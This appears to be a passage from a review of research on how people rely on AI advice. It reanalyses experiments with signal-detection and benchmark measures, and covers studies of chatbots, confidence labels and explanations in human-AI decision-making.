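Paul also cannot recover the 2.4 points just by relying on the AI less. If he went back to 67% and still chose at random, he would no longer over-rely, but he would get about one more invoice wrong. Only someone who chose well would gain the full 2.4 points by moving to the best level. Guo and colleagues accept that in practice a measure aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

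### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these formulas to data from three well-known experiments. In one, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowdworkers. (The hotel-review experiment described earlier was a different one, with a weaker AI.) *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, barely better than chance.

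Lai and Tan compared several displays and measured trust by the share of AI answers that people accepted. Guo and colleagues found that the benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, so even a perfect chooser would have gained little by consulting the people as well as the AI. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

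The participants did worse than the AI alone with every display. A rational decision-maker held to their reliance level would also have done worse than the AI alone, which means that the participants followed the AI too rarely. If they had followed it too often, the best score at their reliance level would have been at least as high as the AI's, as it was for Paul (83.6 against 80).

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues presume that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. This is possible, but the figure is the same for every review, so it could help only by giving people something to weigh against their own doubts about a particular review.

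Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided such a mismatch by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. One task used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The researchers suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI.

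Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on the AI more than the rational decision-maker would have. But this lowered their scores very little, because the best possible score at their level of reliance was close to the benchmark. Accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions lowered their scores far more. Participants scored above the baseline, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

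People can rely on an AI too much and lose little by it. The loss depends on which AI answers a good chooser would accept next after reaching the best level of reliance. In the invoice example, each extra AI answer lowers the score by an average of 0.6 of a point, because when the clerk and the AI disagree about a new supplier, the clerk is right 80% of the time and the AI 20%. If they were right equally often, the extra answers would not change the average score. On a question with four options, both can also be wrong, and then it makes no difference whose answer the person submits.

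In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) showed laypeople profiles of offenders from Pennsylvania. Participants estimated the probability that each offender would be arrested again and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

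Guo and colleagues report that participants did better with probabilities than with yes-or-no predictions. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which subtracts the squared error from 1. If someone correctly believes that an offender has a 60% chance of being arrested again, answering "60%" earns 0.76 points on average and answering "yes" earns 0.60, although both answers express the same belief. Comparing participants who had the AI with unaided people is more informative. Those with the AI beat unaided people on probabilities but only matched them on yes-or-no predictions, so the AI may have improved participants' estimates without improving their decisions.

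The reanalysis also found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This would suggest that answering first helps people rely on an AI the right amount, but not in the right cases. The finding is best treated as unsettled, because when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis by another method in an appendix, they described the opposite effect on reliance loss while stating that all their conclusions held.

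### Too little reliance in other experiments

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including Lai and Tan's, Fogliato's and two from other Bansal tasks. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They switched to its answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, so people were only slightly better than chance at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

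People also changed their minds too rarely. In 100 typical decisions, they disagreed with the AI about 34 times, and the AI was right in about 21 of those cases and wrong in about 13. At the rates above, people would settle 17 or 18 of the 34 correctly, compared with 21 if they always adopted the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling good AI advice from bad and also rely on AI too little.

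The balance varied with the task. On Lai and Tan's reviews, people could have gained a lot just by accepting more of the AI's answers. On Bansal's book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they were already about as willing to accept its answers as to reject them. Accepting more or fewer would not have helped, and they needed to become much better at choosing which ones to accept.

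### Choosing a remedy

The split matters to designers because the two losses call for different information. People who rely on a good AI too little may only need to know its overall accuracy, while people who rely on it in the wrong cases need to know where it fails. If Paul's manager told him that the AI is right about 80% of invoices, he might follow it more and get as many as 80 right. If she told him that it is usually wrong when it disagrees with him about a new supplier, he could get 86 right.

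For the law-school questions, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to succeed, rather than ones meant to adjust their trust in general. They note that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP describe how the model reached its prediction, not how its predictions relate to the truth.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the same four researchers adapted SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to highlight the features that make the AI's prediction useful beyond what people's own decisions already reflect. In an online experiment, people who saw this explanation alongside the ordinary one outperformed unaided people by more than those who saw only the ordinary explanation or none.

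Another remedy is to stop asking people to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. In simulations using the recorded answers of unaided people, it beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and when the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice.

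### What the benchmark assumes

Real cases rarely fall into two groups like the invoices. Every hotel review is a different text, so nobody can count how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like it. In their main results, Guo and colleagues treat each such case as its own kind, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker see the outcome in advance. They acknowledge that this overfits the data and gives only an upper limit for the benchmark. On the invoices, it would raise the benchmark from 86 to 90 and blame Ruth for four points lost to bad luck, which the method was supposed to exclude.

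They therefore also calculated a lower limit, by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on data they had held back. This estimate tends to be too low, because a careful person might notice details that the groups ignore. Both methods showed a large discrimination loss on the law-school questions, which makes the loss more credible than the upper limit alone would.

The calculation also needs independent answers from the person and the AI on representative cases, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. And it assumes that the person's final answer is one of those two, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value in between.

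The diagnosis also depends on the payoff, which is often unknown outside the laboratory. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one. Paul's expected loss is then 44, Ruth's is 12, and the lowest possible loss at Paul's reliance level is 27.2. Over-reliance now accounts for 15.2 of the 32 points between Paul and Ruth, or nearly half, compared with 30% when all mistakes are equally bad. If the ratio is 10, a clerk does best to ignore the AI in every disagreement. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and both formulas divide by zero.

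### Experiments that don't tell people enough

The rational decision-maker knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case, but participants may have had no chance to learn this. In Fogliato's experiment, participants were told the true outcome only for the first 14 profiles, which came without AI predictions, so they couldn't use this feedback to learn when the AI was right.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can't call participants' decisions flawed unless they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 had tasks with a true answer that participants were uncertain about. In all 39, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance. They gave participants enough information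 in every condition in only 7 studies, and in some conditions in another 3. The reports of four studies didn't include enough detail to tell.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its confidence in each prediction. But nobody tells them how often flights are delayed, and the confidence figure isn't the probability that a particular flight will be delayed. The researchers find that participants follow more wrong advice when they see explanations, and report that explanations cause over-reliance. But even a rational participant couldn't have worked out from this information when to follow the AI.

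The same thing could happen with the invoices. Suppose researchers recruit people to do the clerk's job and tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they will probably be right 70% of the time. The researchers don't tell them that the AI does badly with new suppliers. Their best strategy is to follow the AI every time. Against the benchmark of 86, someone who does this loses 6 points to over-reliance, even though they made the best use of what they knew.

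A researcher might reply that people bring their own knowledge, and that real users aren't told these things either. In an earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman and colleagues answer that such a study also tests whether participants happen to share the researchers' assumptions. They recommend counting the person's own first answer as part of the available information, as the 2024 framework does. They also accept that a randomized experiment can show that an AI made people more accurate, even if participants knew too little for researchers to call their decisions bad.

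Payment can cause a similar mismatch. Only 7 of the 39 studies judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount. If a study pays a flat amount but counts every wrong acceptance against participants, they have to guess how much care the researchers expect. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to tell participants the rule for scoring each decision, pay them by that rule, and compare their results with the best score they could have reached.

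## How well do users of language models match their reliance to its reliability?

Several experiments have found that people who consult language models accept most of the answers they get, whether right or wrong. The experiments show little about how often this does harm in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts or questions that made the models wrong unusually often.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

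In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

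In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could use the chatbot, and they consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of all the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of all those where it was set to be wrong, including puzzles where they didn't consult it. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8%.

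The chatbot misled people less than 79.8% of the time, because many of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. Its wrong answers lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points. People consulted it on only about half of those puzzles, so the drop was probably nearer 27 points when they consulted it, assuming they would otherwise have done as well as the unaided group.

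Averaged over its right and wrong answers, the chatbot raised people's scores from about 46% to 51%. A system that is wrong half the time can still help people who would be wrong slightly more often without it. But people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

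Shaw and Nave also tested whether circumstances change how people choose. In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In a third, with 450 people, some earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it, and d′, the measure of discrimination, which is calculated from the two rates.

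| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Pay and feedback made people better at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to accept. They accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, whereas a general warning to distrust the chatbot would probably have lowered both rates. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback, because the same people got both.

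Some of the improvement came from people solving the puzzles better themselves, which makes a chatbot's wrong answer easier to spot. On a puzzle done without the chatbot, pay and feedback raised the success rate from 42.4% to 64.2%. With the chatbot available, they raised it from 49.6% to 63.3%. So the chatbot, which was right half the time, helped only the people who weren't trying hard.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender". They concede that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The rates alone don't show whether someone never thought about the puzzle or thought about it and found the explanation convincing. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and, in the first experiment, to follow its wrong answers.

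### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer and has no better one can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

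The AI was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would likely make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment people could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed, so the later experiments used recorded answers. In the last experiment, people saw the answer without asking for it.

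Some participants in the last three experiments gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

| Experiment | People | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% |
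| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 812 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | 853 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they knew or would have guessed. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 out of 100 to 76.

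People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI for fewer answers and got more questions right (14% instead of 7% in the last experiment), but they still rarely declined to answer. At that experiment's payment rates, the average person would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it, while anyone who said "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

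These figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 film questions and gets 900 right. A researcher who tests users on six of the 100 questions it got wrong will find that they do very badly. The researcher would find the same if the chatbot had got 990 right, because there would still be ten wrong answers to choose from. The experiments show how people behave when given a wrong answer. To work out how many errors people accept in daily life, a researcher would also need to know how often chatbots are wrong and whether people behave the same way when errors are rare.

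Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. If they had usually found chatbots right about films, they could reasonably expect the same here. Hullman and colleagues' objection that participants often know too little for researchers to fault their decisions therefore applies to this study too, though less strongly for participants who had seen the film and remembered the uniform.

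The researchers also put the questions to newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. No participants used these models, so the experiments don't show whether using them would change how willing people are to admit ignorance.

### What readers think the model knows

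A language model's wrong answers would be less of a problem if readers could tell from the text when the model was likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares two estimates of the probability that a model's answer is right. The model's confidence is calculated from its internal scores, which users don't normally see. The reader's confidence is the estimate a person gives after reading the model's answer and explanation.

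They judged each kind of confidence in two ways. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of all answers in the band × |average confidence − share right|).

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. Discrimination is measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for someone who assigns confidence at random and 1 for someone who always rates right answers higher than wrong ones. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and the readers'.

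The traveller with the ferry timetable shows that a user can have a large discrimination gap without a calibration gap. Her chatbot is right about 95% of phrases and 55% of ferry times, and she gives every answer a 75% chance of being right. If she asks about each equally often, three quarters of the answers are right, so her calibration error is zero, but her AUC is only 0.5. If the chatbot's internal confidence is 95% for phrases and 55% for ferry times, its calibration error is also zero, but its AUC is about 0.77 (counting ties as half).

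In the experiments, 301 people each rated answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. For people who saw the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60. Their calibration error was also much larger than the models', mostly because they expected too many of the answers to be right.

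The choice of questions could explain part of that overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A reader who expected them to do as well as usual would have overestimated them. The choice of questions less easily explains the discrimination gap, because a reader can rate a model's right answers higher than its wrong ones even if the model is often wrong.

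A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

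The model's stated confidence had three levels, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at ratings where the stated level matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were smaller. However, people did not choose better answers on the exam questions. They were better at telling when the model might be wrong, but didn't know enough to replace its answer. The task also required them to pick an answer, so they couldn't leave a question open or look it up when they doubted the model.

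### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People also need to know how much a model helps them to decide whether to use it at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research organization METR, tested how well software developers could judge this. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, on open-source projects they regularly worked on. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor Pro, for each task.

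The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The slowdown might have been very small, but the prediction was still far too optimistic. A developer could make this mistake without accepting any bad code, because checking every line the AI wrote and rejecting the errors could take more time than the AI saved.

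The result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks, that began in August 2025. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

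METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

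The missing tasks also make it hard to tell whether developers have become better judges of AI. A developer who refuses to work without it may have learned that it saves them a lot of time, or may be as mistaken as the developers in the first study. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated that AI reduced the time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save a substantial amount. This suggests that they had some idea of where AI would help, though they may still have overestimated how much.

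Developers also say they check what the models produce. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most would not be comfortable putting code from a language model into a live product without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. Senior practitioners did this less than others.

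A developer who asks a model first and then tests its code may accept very few errors, so asking first is not necessarily a sign of over-reliance, although the survey treats it as one. The survey didn't examine anyone's code, so it can't show whether the reviews people described were thorough enough to catch mistakes.

The study's rating scales may also overstate addiction-like behaviour. On most questions about it, more than half the participants chose "often" or "very often". But when they described in their own words what would happen if the tools were unavailable, 35 of the 119 said it would make little or no difference, and only a few mentioned any emotional reaction. The researchers did not seek a representative sample, and they warn against generalizing from the one they used.

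### When errors are rare

In the experiments on accepting answers, the models were wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a working tool. GPT-4o was wrong about half the time in the puzzles, Step 3.5 Flash was wrong about nearly every film, and the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested were wrong on 37% to 50% of the questions. People who use a more reliable model have less reason to watch for mistakes and get less practice at spotting them.

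According to signal detection theory, sensible users will accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers as those become rarer. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1, where d′ measures how well she can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and all mistakes are equally bad. If the model is right in half of her disagreements with it, she makes the fewest mistakes by accepting 31% of its wrong answers. If it is right in 90% of them, she does best with a much lower threshold for accepting answers, which lets through about 96% of the wrong ones. Because the model is wrong less often, she still accepts fewer wrong answers in total, about 10 in every 100 disagreements compared with 15 before.

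Accepting a large share of a good model's wrong answers therefore doesn't by itself show that someone relies on it too much, because the right share depends on how much harm the errors do. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the same person should accept only about 54% of the wrong answers from the model that is right 90% of the time, and accepting 96% of them would be relying on it far too much.

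The calculation also assumes that she looks at each answer as carefully as before. If she stops looking because she almost never finds anything wrong, her d′ falls as well, and she will miss errors she could once have caught. The older experiments give some reason to expect this, since people with other tasks to do missed failures in automation that usually worked. But those people were watching instruments for a malfunction, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer has to judge whether a plausible sentence is true.

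There is little direct evidence for language models. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the number of wrong answers the AI gave varied by chance from person to person, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. That suggests people don't notice the error rate when nobody tells them which answers were wrong, but each person saw only seven puzzles and the wrong answers were chosen to be tempting. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

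## Do explanations and confidence scores calibrate reliance or only raise it?

Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's answers without making them better at rejecting the wrong ones. Confidence scores can increase acceptance and also help people reject wrong answers, but only if the scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) groups ways of calibrating trust into giving people information, making them think harder, and teaching them about AI. Explanations, confidence scores and statements of a system's limits all give information, and a designer can add them to a screen without changing how anyone works. To judge whether these features calibrate reliance, researchers have to check whether people accept more of the system's right answers, reject more of its wrong ones, or do one at the expense of the other.

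### What makes a cue useful

Suppose the invoice AI labels each answer "high confidence" or "low confidence". When a clerk disagrees with the AI, she adopts its answer if the label is "high" and keeps her own if it is "low". Her score then depends on how the AI assigns the labels.

| When the label is "high" | AI answers adopted | Invoices right |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing suppliers only | 20 | 86 |
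| Every invoice | 30 | 80 |
| Two thirds of invoices, at random | 20 | about 77 |
| New suppliers only | 10 | 64 |

In the first row, the labels show which answers to rely on, so Ruth doesn't have to judge that herself, and even Paul would get 86. In the second, the label is the same for every answer, so it can change how much she relies on the AI but not which answers she picks. In the last, the label varies in the wrong direction, and she scores below the 70 she would get without the AI.

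To calibrate reliance, a cue therefore has to differ between right and wrong answers, and the user has to interpret that difference correctly. A clerk who ignored the good labels and accepted every answer would still get only 80 right.

Explanations also calibrate reliance only if they help people distinguish the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. If the AI writes "this amount is unusual for this supplier" beside every invoice it flags, the sentence will look as convincing beside a genuine invoice as beside a fraudulent one. The clerk may accept more of the AI's answers after reading it, but she can't use it to decide which ones to accept.

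### Explanations that persuade

The best-known evidence comes from the 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues, including the one on law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. In signal detection terms, the explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, using reference pictures. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI identified 7 of the 12 birds correctly, so it was about as accurate as the participants.

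One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw the photograph with SHAP highlighting on the parts that most influenced the AI. A third group saw two similar photographs from the AI's training data, and a fourth saw those two photographs with highlighting. The table shows RAIR (how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) and RSR (how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong).

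| Shown with the AI's answer | RAIR | RSR | Sum | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 89% | 130% | 7.2 |
| Highlighting | 33% | 84% | 117% | 4.1 |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% | 128% | 7.3 |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 50% | 73% | 123% | 5.5 |

People who saw similar photographs adopted more of the AI's right answers but also gave up more of their own right answers. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the sum of RAIR and RSR, which would be 100% for someone who chose at random, was almost the same as without any explanation. The gain in accuracy was also almost the same.

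The fall in RSR is better established than the rise in RAIR. RSR was between 1.0 and 24.6 points lower (95% confidence interval) in the two groups that saw similar photographs, taken together, than in the group that saw no explanation. Their RAIR was significantly higher only in comparisons that included the group that saw highlighting alone. Each person's scores are based on very few birds, and the researchers entered 50% for anyone who had no relevant case.

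In a second task, participants guessed the AI's answer to four new photographs, using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who saw two photographs of the species it had chosen guessed its answer correctly 34 percentage points (± 21) more often than people who saw comparable highlighting. So the photographs helped people predict the AI's answers, even though they had led people to accept more of its wrong answers in the first task.

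If the AI mistakes one species for another, the most similar photographs in its training data may well show the species it wrongly chose. Someone who already suspects a mistake can use these photographs to see where it came from, but to everyone else they look like evidence that the AI is right.

Casolin and colleagues also review experiments with conflicting results about which style of explanation works best. In a text task with only two possible answers, Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR. Wang and Yin found that feature-based explanations helped people both accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify wrong advice, while features had no significant effect. These results are hard to explain if one style is better in every task, but they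 make sense if a style can expose the AI's errors in one task and hide them in another.

Explanations can also make people rely on AI too little. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cabitza and colleagues in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations made people wary of the AI's advice, and they rejected it even when it was right.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

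An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it helps people check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose five studies Casolin and colleagues summarize, treat checking as a choice people make when the risk of accepting a wrong answer outweighs the time and effort of checking. In these studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more often when accuracy earned a larger reward.

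Suppose that checking would reveal any mistake. A person who thinks this way will check if

k < pL,

where k is the cost of checking, p is the probability that the AI is wrong, and L is what a wrong acceptance would cost that person. If p is 10% and passing a fraudulent invoice costs the firm $5,000, a check is worth up to $500 to the firm. But the clerk doesn't pay the $5,000. If a mistake costs her only a reprimand that she would pay $10 to avoid, she will check only when it takes less than $1 worth of effort. Her firm could raise L by rewarding accuracy, or lower k by giving her explanations that are quicker to use.

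The same calculation suggests why people in experiments may ignore explanations. Casolin and colleagues paid online workers a bonus of $0.05 for each correct final answer. The AI was wrong about 5 of the 12 birds, so checking its answers would have added at most about two cents per bird to a worker's bonus.

For the clerk, a useful explanation might be "the bank account on this invoice differs from the one in the contract". She can compare the two numbers in seconds, and if the AI has made a mistake, she will see that they match. An explanation like this makes checking faster and shows anyone who checks when the AI's reason is false.

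References in a chatbot's answer can work in the same way, but only for readers who open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell when they checked the references and found them inaccurate. People also trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not the answers were accurate.

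A link beside the ferry time would probably reassure the traveller even if it led to last year's timetable, and she would have to open it to find out. If the chatbot attaches a link to every answer, the presence of a link can't help her decide which answers to rely on. Steyvers and colleagues found that the length of an explanation is no better guide.

### Confidence scores that point the wrong way

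A confidence score normally varies from answer to answer, so it has a better chance of separating right answers from wrong ones. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people respond to this variation. As Fregosi and colleagues describe the study, participants were more likely to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. The scores helped them identify cases where following the AI was risky.

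This is an improvement only if the scores are accurate. Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer, labeled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers had scripted both the answers and the labels. The system was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot had solved only about 26% on their own.

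The label was accurate on 8 of the puzzles, where the system gave a right answer with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence. It was misleading on 7, where the system gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right one with low confidence. The other 5 had medium confidence. Fregosi and colleagues call the accurate labels "calibrated" and the misleading ones "miscalibrated", but confidence calibration usually describes a whole set of answers, not a single one. Their two kinds of label are closer to the first and last rows of the invoice table.

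Accurate labels raised the share of puzzles participants solved by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers, while misleading labels raised it by 2 points.

Both kinds of decision were better when the confidence labels were accurate. People who were initially wrong switched to the system's right answer more often than they kept their own, but they mostly kept their wrong answer when the system gave the right one with low confidence. People who were initially right usually kept their answer when the system was wrong, but they switched more often when the label was "high" than when it was "low".

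The experiment therefore shows that people follow confidence labels whether or not doing so helps them, but not that they can tell whether the labels are reliable. Fregosi and colleagues suspect that participants partly sensed the labels' reliability, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when its label was accurate (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09). But the ratings depended much more on whether the label showed high or low confidence (2.48 compared with 1.87).

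Part of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the ones with accurate labels may have been easier to solve with a hint. Misleading labels could also still do harm despite the 2-point gain. If the participants were like those in the pilot, they would have solved few puzzles without help, so the labels had few right answers to turn wrong. People who are better at their task have more right answers to lose.

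### Scores that are too high or too low

A confidence score can also be too high or too low on average. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. For each photograph, people named the city, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. They did 10 practice photographs and 30 that counted.

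The AI was right about 70% of the photographs for every group, slightly more than the 65% people managed alone. Its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. In the first experiment, the researchers didn't tell the 126 participants whether the confidence scores were accurate. During practice in the second experiment, with another 126 people, they told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, marked each of their answers, and reported the AI's overall accuracy.

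Li and colleagues call it misuse when a person switches to a wrong AI answer and disuse when a person doesn't switch to a right one. Someone who was right from the start had no need to switch, which may be why the disuse rates are so high. The differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

| AI's average confidence | Help in practice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
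|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% (about right) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% (about right) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Without help, people accepted more wrong answers when the confidence scores were too high, but no more right ones. When the scores were too low, they rejected more right answers and accepted no fewer wrong ones. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognized the problem, and most of the rest thought the scores were about right.

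With help, about three quarters of people recognized it, but they didn't make better decisions. When the AI was overconfident, misuse (following its wrong answers) fell by about 10 percentage points, but disuse (rejecting its correct answers) rose by about 7, and accuracy did not change significantly. People had become more cautious about all the AI's answers, not just the wrong ones.

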